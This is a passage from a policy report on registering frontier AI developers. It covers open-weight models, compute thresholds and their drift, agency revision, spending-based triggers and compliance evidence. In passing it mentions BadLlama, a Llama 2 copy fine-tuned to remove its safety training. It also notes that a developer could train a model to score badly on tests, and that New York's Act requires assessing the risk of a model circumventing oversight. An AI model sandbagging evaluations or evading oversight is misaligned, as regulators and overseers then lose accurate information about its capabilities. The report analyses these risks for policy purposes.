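On either reading, the start-up stays off New York's register because its revenue is too low. At most it would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports. The cloud company doesn't have to register for hosting the model either. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The Act's penalty clause is loosely worded, but it should not apply to the cloud company. The clause applies where there is no current disclosure "as required by this section", and the section doesn't require one from a host.

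| Party | Carnegie proposal (2023) | Model families (2024) | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Registers the model | Registers the model and confirms the entry twice a year | Registers itself |
| Start-up | Unclear | Reports a version name or makes a full submission, depending on the rules for outsiders | Does not register |
| Cloud company | May not offer an unregistered model | Checks the register | No duty |
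| Law firms | May not use an unregistered model | Check the register | No duty |

### What a ban on use does to each of them

Suppose officials remove the laboratory's model from the register because the laboratory lied about its training data. Under a ban on unregistered models, the laboratory must close its own service and stop offering the download. The cloud company must stop selling access, which officials can easily check, and the law firms must find another supplier.

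The start-up's position depends on how it registered. If its version relied on the laboratory's entry, it loses its product because of a false statement that it didn't make and cannot correct, which is hard on an innocent business. If its version had its own entry, it can carry on, but so can anyone else who registered a slightly altered copy before the ban, which leaves a nearly identical model in lawful use. If the bill doesn't specify which rule applies, officials or a court will have to decide.

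People who run the model at home are much harder to reach. Hadfield and colleagues sometimes word their proposed ban as covering use of a model's "services", which someone running a downloaded copy does not buy, and sometimes as covering any use of the model. McKernon and colleagues concede that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would be a poor use of public resources, and expect the ban to work best between businesses. That is realistic, but it means the ban would be more likely to stop a law firm than a criminal running a copy on his own machine.

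A ban can also take effect by accident. If a developer that must confirm its entry twice a year goes bankrupt, or its volunteers lose interest, nobody is left to confirm it. Businesses that still depend on the model would then be breaking the law. They would also have little contractual protection. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to assure large clients that their models are registered, but open licences usually disclaim warranties, and a company that downloaded a free file has no contract to renegotiate. Letting a user take over an abandoned entry would solve most of this problem.

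### The case from open-source critics

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the best-known argument for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published in July 2023. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never cause harm. In his view, a law that insists on safe models therefore forces developers to keep the weights private and sell access through a narrow service. People with the full model can do far more than people limited to the service, so power becomes concentrated in a few companies. Others will try to steal the weights or train their own models. Howard thinks the public would be safer if many experts could study the strongest models and build defences, as they do in computer security.

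Howard was criticising a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and perhaps licences, and his argument is much weaker against registration. A duty to file information doesn't require developers to guarantee anything, so it doesn't force them to keep their weights private and offer their models only as a service. Howard himself suggests that regulation could require information about how developers built and trained their models, which he compares to nutrition labels. He wants users to have that information, whereas the academic registry proposals would keep most of it confidential.

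Howard's argument is stronger against the ban on use. If officials can cancel a model's entry because its developer has no control over copies, releasing the weights becomes a reason for removal, and developers will keep them private. Fully enforcing the ban would also mean monitoring what people run at home. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who warned that exhaustive enforcement through computer chips would require policing citizens' use of their personal computers and considered this unacceptable. A register without a ban on private use avoids this objection.

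Howard also argues that the law should regulate use rather than development, because a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Harm does require use, but a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. New York's Act requires large developers to assess the risks of such internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Guha and colleagues write that "researchers should be mobilized, not encumbered", an objection that applies directly to registration. Much of what governments and the public know about large models comes from researchers who study open ones, so registration that burdens these researchers could reduce the information it was meant to increase.

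The strength of this objection depends mostly on whether altered copies need their own entries. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models in 2023 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. If only 1% had needed entries, the register would have had 1,200 entries and, with confirmations twice a year, 2,400 updates to process annually. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to report under its rule. A register that covers only the original developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all of the researchers.

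### How many open-weight developers a threshold catches

Advocates reply that few open-weight developers train models large enough to register. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 supported this in 2024. The model had 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, or 39% of New York's threshold.

Many newer models are sparse, with only a small share of their parameters active for each token. The compute estimate depends on that share. Even a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is 9% of the threshold.

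Volunteers are even further from reaching 10^26 operations. Howard suggests that gamers could lend their graphics cards to train open models together. If 100,000 people each lent a card for eight hours a day, and each card performed 2 × 10^13 useful operations a second, they would need almost five years to reach that total.

The reply is weaker if it means that open-weight developers are small. In late 2026 many of the leading ones are large companies outside the United States. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group that publishes the Qwen models, is far above New York's revenue floor, as is Meta. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta among more than a hundred signatories of an industry letter supporting open weights. Large companies like these can afford to register, and some of them could pass the compute threshold with a single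 larger training run, but the foreign ones might still not file.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of the newest open models have already passed the compute threshold. They can count the parameters in a published file, but they can't tell from it how many tokens the developer used or how much reinforcement learning followed, both of which count toward New York's threshold. A supporter of registration could fairly argue that this is a reason to require it.

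The reply also fails for bills that set a low threshold for particular risks. McKernon and colleagues suggest registering a model trained with only 10^23 operations if someone has shown that it makes cyberattacks or biological weapons easier to develop. A model with seven billion parameters reaches that level after training on 2.4 trillion tokens, and a good home computer can run it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If the industry is right, this clause could cover many open models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

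### Registering once

Another reply is that the original developer can register once and everyone downstream can rely on its entry. In the example, the start-up would cite the laboratory's registration number and the cloud company would check it. This would remove nearly all the paperwork for small developers and researchers.

A registry entry for an open-weight model may no longer describe the copy that people use. McKernon and colleagues give the example of BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned to remove its safety training. A government that looked up Llama 2 would find test results for a model that refused dangerous requests, although BadLlama answered them. Guha and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, better prompts and added software can raise a model's capabilities after officials have decided that it doesn't need to be registered.

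A bill could require a new registration from anyone who adds more than 20% to a model's original compute. For the laboratory's model, that would be 2.4 × 10^25 operations, or about $13 million of computing at the price assumed earlier, so hardly any academic project would have to register. But removing a model's safety training costs a tiny fraction of that. A rule based on capabilities would cover a copy modified in this way, but only if people who modify models had to test them, which is the burden on research that Guha and colleagues want to avoid. The compute rule is good enough if governments want the register only to see who is building the largest models, but it would do little to help them find dangerous copies.

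### Exempting research and open source

New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at its own universities. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the university exemption as a difference from California's law. The exemption does not cover a university in Massachusetts, a non-profit research institute or an independent researcher. Most of them are below the revenue floor for registration anyway, but a large private university with a hospital can have more than $500 million in revenue.

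The Act has a second allowance that may help researchers more. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a laboratory can send unreleased weights to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report. Posting the weights publicly would not qualify, even if many who download them are researchers.

Exempting open-source models altogether is harder to justify. McKernon and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source software from many obligations unless it is part of a general-purpose or high-risk system. They think even this exemption could become more dangerous as models improve. A blanket exemption from registration would remove open-weight models from the government's view, even though nobody can withdraw them after release. It would also let a company with billions in revenue avoid filing by publishing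 its weights. Anthropic, which did not sign the industry letter, supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", according to Astral Codex Ten. Using that as the test for an exemption would require someone to evaluate each model first.

### Clauses that decide the matter

The definition of "developer" should make clear whether a person is responsible only for the computing they used, or also for computing that an earlier developer used. It should also cover groups without a legal entity, or specify who can file on their behalf. A host should count as a developer only if it trains a model.

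Legislators also need to define carefully what the law regulates. In June 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) criticized a Californian bill, SB 1047, and recommended regulating systems in use instead of models. Howard then learned from a legislative committee that the bill's original definitions had been meant to cover systems, and that a drafting error had caused the problem. In the example, a register of systems would require the cloud company to file, and it knows least about how the laboratory trained the model.

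A bill needs to specify which changes to a registered model require a new registration. Anyone who makes such changes should have to file only a short form with the original model's registration number and a list of the changes. The bill should also let businesses keep using a model whose developer has disappeared, and specify whether modified copies remain legal after officials cancel the original's registration.

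An exemption works better if it depends on the activity rather than the institution. Exempting "any person who modifies a registered model for research, and does not sell access to the result" would cover the Massachusetts university and the independent researcher, but the laboratory that trained the model would still have to register it.

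## Choosing a threshold that does not go out of date

Even a bill that defines developers and exemptions carefully can cover the wrong models within a few years, because the compute threshold stays the same while the technology changes. Some critics say fixed thresholds miss models that have become dangerous, others say they end up covering models that have become ordinary, and both can be right about the same threshold.

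### Why legislators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of training compute as a trigger for legal duties. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and companies do so anyway because large runs are expensive. The firm that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out most small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that training with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and with 10^26 about $70 million.

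Compute is connected to danger only indirectly. More compute reduces a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or if it fails. None of these links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

It is also unclear which operations should count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that a statute would have to settle whether the total includes operations that generated artificial training data, operations repeated after a crash, and training that continues after release as a model learns from its users. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a company uses 9 × 10^25 on a successful run and another 2 × 10^25 on work that it throws away. The company would be above the threshold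 in a state that counts the discarded work and below it in a state that does not.

Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method isn't critical, since the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right about small disputes, because at that rate a 10% difference in counting equals about 25 days of growth. Continual learning is a bigger problem, because a rule that counted every operation performed after release would eventually put any popular model over the threshold.

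### How a fixed number drifts

Each year, better model designs, training methods and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This is called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the law passed will need 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* operations after *t* years.

With threefold progress a year, the requirement after three years is 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. With sixfold progress, it is 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. Both rates are assumptions, and after three years their results differ by a factor of eight. Heim and Koessler describe research on the true rate as sparse. Researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance to use or at what stage of a model's development to apply it, so progress could be threefold on one measure and sixfold on another.

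Chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so it grows about 2.7-fold in three years. At the price assumed earlier in this report, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million. Three years later, training a model with the same capability would cost about $770,000 if algorithmic progress were threefold a year, and $96,000 if it were sixfold. Many university laboratories could then afford to train a model that only a few companies could afford before, and they would use less than 4% of the threshold.

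But the largest developers keep making their training runs larger. The next table compares the thresholds a legislature would need for two purposes, assuming the largest runs grow fourfold a year.

| Years after the law passes | To keep covering the same capability (threefold progress) | To keep covering the same capability (sixfold progress) | To keep covering only the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
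| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

By the third year, the thresholds for the two purposes differ by a factor of about 1,700 with threefold progress and almost 14,000 with sixfold progress. A threshold left at 10^26 is therefore too high for one purpose and too low for the other. If a bill names its purpose, readers can at least tell which way the threshold should move.

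The capability columns show the fastest cuts that algorithmic progress alone could justify, but the same capability can become less dangerous over time. If hospitals and power companies improve their defences against hacking, perhaps with the help of AI, a model that could have shut them down in one year may be much less dangerous three years later. Heim and Koessler add that officials may discover that models of a certain size are safer than they feared, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

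### How many models will pass it

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed various thresholds. They start from the total computing used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers will use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. Finally, they draw models at random until each size class has used up its share, and repeat the simulation a thousand times.

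The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

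An estimated 23 models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. To keep covering about two dozen models, a legislature would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years, from 10^25 in 2024 to 10^26 in 2026 and 10^27 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and the true counts fell within its intervals. However, data from those same years went into the model, which weakens the test. Some of the intervals were also wide. The one for models above 10^23 operations in 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the true count was 54. The forecast also relies on a database of notable models, which misses some others, and it leaves out modified versions. But it includes models available only in countries such as China, which an American or European law might not reach.

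Kumar and Manning worry that the growing number of models could strain governments and burden more developers. That problem is serious if every model needs an evaluation, but smaller if the law only requires filing. If a register held 81 models and each had to be confirmed twice a year, officials would process 162 updates a year, which a small office could manage. New York registers developers rather than models, so its register would have even fewer entries. The objection that a fixed threshold becomes too broad is therefore fairly weak against a law that only requires registration, as long as the form stays short and small firms are exempt.

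### What training compute leaves out

The objection that a threshold becomes too narrow is harder to answer, because developers have found several ways to make models more capable without much more training compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while staying below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. A student with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take only 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, however many its teacher needed.

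A law could count the operations that the teacher used to write the student's training data. A recital in the EU's AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes the generation of synthetic data in the total. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a teacher with 500 billion parameters could write a trillion tokens with 10^24 operations. The student's total would rise to 7.3 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models directly, but it now counts only operations.

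Reinforcement learning after the main training run has weakened the link further. The model attempts problems such as proofs or programming tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI used this method to train o1, which was released in September 2024 and reasons at length before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, the equally small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

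Developers once used about 1% of a model's training compute for this later stage, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates of 10 to 20% by 2025. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only the main run, partly because the later stage used so little compute, and that advice now looks dated. But even counting every operation underestimates the effect of the later stage, because its operations can add far more capability than the same number in the main run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. On those figures, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26.

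A user can also get more capability from a model after training by using more computation to run it. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer, or if it makes many attempts and a program selects the best. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens and 10^17 to write a million. The training total doesn't include this computation, because the model's weights stay the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that hundreds of small models working on parts of one task could be as dangerous as a single large model, and the training total doesn't include the computation used to run them either.

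*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation of this kind could raise a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it. But the essay notes that performance tends to level off, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. Getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. The essay also reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, showing that performance kept rising as computation increased 10,000-fold.

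Legislators cannot easily count this computation toward the threshold. A developer files before it knows how much computation its customers will use on each question, and the amount will vary between customers. The essay suggests that adding a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 might save the approach, but that would also cover more harmless models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation, cheap fine-tuning and extra computation during use among the main threats to compute thresholds.

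### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker predicted much of this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that thresholds are "likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so in her view nobody knows where a threshold belongs. She adds that models trained with far less compute than either threshold already produce toxic text and leak private training data.

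Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is more than the 5.3 × 10^23 that a 176-billion-parameter model would use on half a trillion tokens. Some of the small models in such comparisons may therefore have used as much compute as the large ones they beat. Her examples are good evidence against parameter thresholds but weaker evidence against compute thresholds. Her argument about better data and training methods does apply to compute thresholds, because both reduce the operations a developer needs.

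Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They accept that a government can't determine from compute which safety measures a model needs. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter, then test the models it picks out and decide which measures those need. American environmental regulators similarly measure the concentration of a contaminant and carry out a full risk assessment only if it exceeds a set level.

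Their general rule is that a cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. This helps the case for registration, which is among the lightest duties a government can impose. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer fills in an unnecessary form. A licensing law that covered the same model could keep it off the market.

The defence is weaker for models the filter misses. Officials can correct a mistake about a registered model, because they have its entry and can ask questions. A model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, so nobody in government looks at it. Distillation and reasoning models have made overlooking a model the more worrying kind of mistake.

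Events since 2024 have supported each side on different points. Hooker wrote that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 and warned that a threshold set too high would be decorative. By April 2025, two public models had exceeded it, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning, whose median forecast is 24 models by the end of 2026. Her warning about computation at the time of use has held up better. Two months after her essay, OpenAI released o1, which relies on such computation, and nearly every other leading company copied the approach.

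Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to change gradually, and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. The success of small reasoning models in mathematics and coding counts against this. However, Heim and Koessler pointed out that some of these improvements work better on larger models, so the companies with the most compute may still have the strongest systems. Compute remains a fair way to find those companies, though it has become a worse way to find every model that matters.

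### Letting an agency revise the number

The simplest remedy is to let officials change the threshold. In the EU, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. This notice works like registration, but much heavier duties follow, including evaluation, risk reduction and cybersecurity. To correct mistakes in either direction, the AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as its number of users.

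Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. The article mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler point out that these are different problems. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware lets more companies afford to pass the threshold but doesn't make the models above it more dangerous, which is, if anything, a reason to raise it.

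In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

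Bertuzzi's two reports were a little over eight months apart. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by about half if algorithmic progress were threefold a year, and by about 70% if it were sixfold. The EU also amended the AI Act itself in July 2026, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments did not suspend or defer the existing duties on general-purpose models. Officials who have the power to revise a threshold quickly evidently won't necessarily do so. Heim and Koessler had recommended examining the threshold at least every couple of months.

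California's legislature tried to correct for drift in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that critics expected falling prices to bring in more models, so legislators added a condition that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. At the prices assumed above, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and about 4.8 × 10^26 three years later. The cost condition would have raised the threshold automatically as chips improved. This would have kept cheaper projects out, but it would also have left more small, capable models uncovered.

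A legislature that prefers to have an agency keep the threshold current must decide how far to trust it. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) distinguishes between a definition written into a statute by a legislature and one written into a regulation by an agency. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature. In comments on California's draft report on frontier AI policy, LawAI acknowledges worries that agencies might extend the law well beyond what legislators intended, or might not know enough to update it well.

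LawAI recommends regular reviews on a fixed timetable, a set procedure for changes, a competent agency with enough money and expert advice, and limits on what the agency can change. A bill could, for instance, let the agency move the threshold once a year by no more than a factor of ten, after publishing its reasons. That would let the agency keep up with any column of the table above, since the fastest requires a sixfold cut each year. Developers would know the most the threshold could change before their next training run. Such limits answer much of the fear that the agency will overreach, though they can't make an unwilling agency act.

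### A threshold tied to the largest model

A threshold that adjusts itself doesn't depend on an agency's willingness to act. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model at least a tenth its size. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together run from 6 to 35. A registry's workload would stay roughly constant, which would suit an office with a fixed budget.

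The rule has some practical drawbacks. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so the regulator would have to learn the size of the largest run and publish the resulting threshold before other developers could tell whether they had to file. One unusually large run could also exempt many others. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a new model identical to the previous leader would be exactly at the threshold. Fixing each developer's threshold on the day training starts would at least stop it from changing during a run.

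A more basic objection is that a model's danger doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after ten companies have trained larger ones. A moving threshold suits a law meant to show officials what the leading companies are doing, but it is a poor fit for a law about dangerous capabilities, because the threshold rises every year while the compute needed for those capabilities falls.

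Hadfield would base the threshold on what government does not yet understand, and she expects it to change over time. Officials could sensibly raise it once they understand models of a certain size, because they would no longer need every new one to be registered. But her approach does not fit well with any compute threshold. When o1-mini appeared, its method was new and governments had little experience of such models, so by her reasoning it counted as a frontier model. A threshold based on size would probably have missed it. She accepts that smaller models may need regulation later.

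Hooker proposes a percentile threshold, which would adjust automatically to cover some top fraction of the models released each year, judged by several measures of performance as well as compute. The number of models covered would depend on which ones officials count. The top 1% would be more than a thousand models if they counted everything on Hugging Face, but only one if they used a list of 100 notable models. Officials also can't calculate a year's percentile until the year is over, so they would probably have to use the previous year's.

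### Testing what a model can do

A law could require registration of any model that shows dangerous skills in testing, since capability is a better guide to danger than compute is. Third Way's Sexton wants definitions to take account of capability for roughly this reason. A rule based on capability wouldn't need adjusting as algorithms improve, because it would apply to a dangerous model however little compute its developer had used.

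A capability trigger is difficult to use because someone has to test the model first. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, that researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A developer can also choose favourable tests or train its model to score badly. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability trigger can't give officials notice of a planned training run.

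Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Registration brings only light duties, so this incentive would be weaker than under a licensing law, but it wouldn't disappear. A bill could remove it by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, but the law would then require testing as well as registration.

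Effective compute is a compromise between the two measures. It multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of its methods relative to those of an older model. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations by methods six times as efficient would have an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26. In principle, this corrects for algorithmic progress. But regulators would have to agree on the older model and on the measure of performance, and developers would have to reveal how efficient their methods were. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute internally but that regulators not use it for now.

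A law could instead count users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does when it imposes extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users. A user count measures how many people a failure might affect. But the number is unknown before release, and a model with few users could still be dangerous.

### Registering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their paper, written before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, includes sample wording that would cover a developer if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or planned to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they also suggest counting only spending on computing.

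Legislators would need to revise a trigger based on the company rather than the model less often, because companies change more slowly than models do. A covered company couldn't escape the rules by distilling its best model into a smaller one or by moving computation from training to use. The law also wouldn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on whatever it had built, including methods and internal systems that customers never see. American regulators already treat many banks and insurers this way, because their products change too fast for product-by-product rules.

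The definitions are still difficult, though. The sample wording covers research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which a company's lawyers could dispute more easily than a count of operations. A company might also split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience looking through such arrangements, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide one.

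Their other, more important concession is that a spending trigger would miss companies well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them, a problem for which they have no very good answer. The example figure of $1 billion is high. At the price assumed earlier, it buys about 1.8 × 10^27 operations, so a company could train several models above 10^26 in a year and still fall below the trigger.

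A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider regulating a whole company once it has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's register is similar but adds a revenue floor. The table shows how four triggers would apply to three imaginary developers in 2028, assuming the largest training run is 5 × 10^27 operations.

| Developer | Models above 10^26 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest | Companies spending over $1 billion on research | New York's register |
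|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory with $4 billion in research spending and $20 billion in revenue, which trained the largest model and now releases a distilled one trained with 2 × 10^25 | Misses the distilled model | Misses the distilled model | Covers the company | Covers the company |
| A start-up with $80 million in research spending and $10 million in revenue, whose model used 1.2 × 10^26 | Covers the model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
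| A company with $600 million in research spending and $2 billion in revenue, whose best model used 6 × 10^25 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Triggers based on the company clearly work better for the leading laboratory. The start-up's model is no longer near the frontier, so failing to cover it matters only if models of that size have turned out to be dangerous. The third developer is the hard case because none of the four triggers covers its model, even though, with threefold algorithmic progress, that model would match one that needed 1.8 × 10^26 operations a year earlier.

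New York's register also has a gap in the first case, because it covers the laboratory but the statute's list of required information includes nothing about the distilled model. A bill could close this gap by requiring each covered company to list all its general-purpose models, whatever their compute, with a short entry for the smaller ones.

For the third developer, a bill could borrow the EU's idea and let officials name a company below the threshold if they have published evidence that its models match those above it. Critics will object that this gives officials discretion over who has to register. The objection is reasonable, but less serious if a named company only has to file a form and can appeal.

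## Whether the register would be complete and accurate

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the register could be incomplete or inaccurate. Some developers above the threshold may never register, some may file false information, and others may arrange their work so that the duty to register doesn't apply to them. Officials would have to look in different places to notice each problem, and they would miss some cases.

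### Developers who do not file

The largest body of evidence comes from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database of medical trials. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials (usually companies, universities or hospitals) to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post results within a year of collecting the last data. Guha and colleagues cite the database to warn that registration is not simple. They report that almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the rules.

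The original investigation, by the journal Science (2020), covered 4,768 trials whose results were due by September 2019. It put the figure at more than 55%, counting results that were late or never arrived as violations. It used data from TrialsTracker, a University of Oxford website that automatically collects information from the database. Of the 184 sponsors with at least five trials due, 30 had never met a deadline.

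The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine sponsors up to $12,103 a day. TrialsTracker estimated that the fines could have exceeded $6 billion, but the agency had not demanded any. An FDA official said that the agency had limited resources and encouraged voluntary compliance. He also said that it would not simply accept outsiders' lists of violators, because judging a violation required information that wasn't public.

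Enforcement has changed little since. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after finding no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered. This may not be an improvement on 55%, because the FDA's figure doesn't count trials whose results arrived late. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) also notes that the agency did not disclose which years it examined. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), the agency has issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones, but has yet to fine anyone.

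All of these trials were already in the database, so outsiders could see that results were missing. A register of AI developers would expose the same kind of lapse. New York's DIGIT, for example, could easily list every developer whose two-yearly renewal was late. But a developer that never filed would have no entry and no renewal date, just as an unregistered trial would not be among the 4,768.

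The evidence on first registration is more encouraging. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared psychiatric and neurological drug trials that the 2007 law covered with earlier ones that it did not. Sponsors had registered 65 of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for 10. They had registered and posted results for all 41 of the trials the law covered. The comparison is small and cannot rule out other causes, but a plausible reason for the full compliance is that these sponsors wanted the FDA's permission to sell a drug, and McDermott notes that an applicant must certify that it has met its reporting duties.

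An AI register without licensing gives officials no point at which the developer needs something from them. The ban on unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues propose would create one, because a developer would have to register a model before selling it. New York relies on its daily fine, but it has far fewer registrants to pursue than the FDA, and an office with 15 names on its list can phone all of them.

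### What federal agencies left out of their own inventories

A 2020 executive order required American federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. In October and November 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public material by hand for inventories from up to 220 agencies, as reported in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). Nearly half of the agencies had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The search would have missed any inventory that an agency compiled but did not publish, but the order required publication.

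GAO, Congress's audit office, then compared the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with federal guidance in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, and three reported none. Fifteen of the 20 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some omitted required details, such as whether a system was already in use, and two had listed systems that they later decided weren't AI. Guha and colleagues add that Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI.

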